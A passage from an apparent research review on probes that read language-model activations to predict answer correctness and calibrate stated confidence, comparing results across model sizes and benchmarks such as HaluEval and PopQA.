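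M. R. Bhandari and colleagues tried to improve transfer by removing misleading clues such as answer length (*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, 2026). They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word. After training on trivia, the probes reached 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, better than ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. However, the balancing does not remove every clue. If short answers are right 70% of the time, "True" after a short answer is also accurate 70% of the time, and the non-linear probes in this study could learn that combination.

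The main experiments on stated confidence used small models. Miao and Ungar's had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues' mostly had 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search on Qwen2.5 7B and again found mainly middle and late MLP blocks. Steering these blocks lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. Kumaran and colleagues' results extend to models with up to 27 billion parameters. Probes seem to work better in larger models. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), the larger models gave the best results, and one with 32 billion parameters reached an AUROC above 0.9 on competition maths.

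Larger models' stated confidence may also leave out less of what they represent internally. On simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.835 for Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes reading the activations of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS before it answered predicted its success less well as its reasoning effort increased. All these methods need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot run the same tests on closed commercial models.
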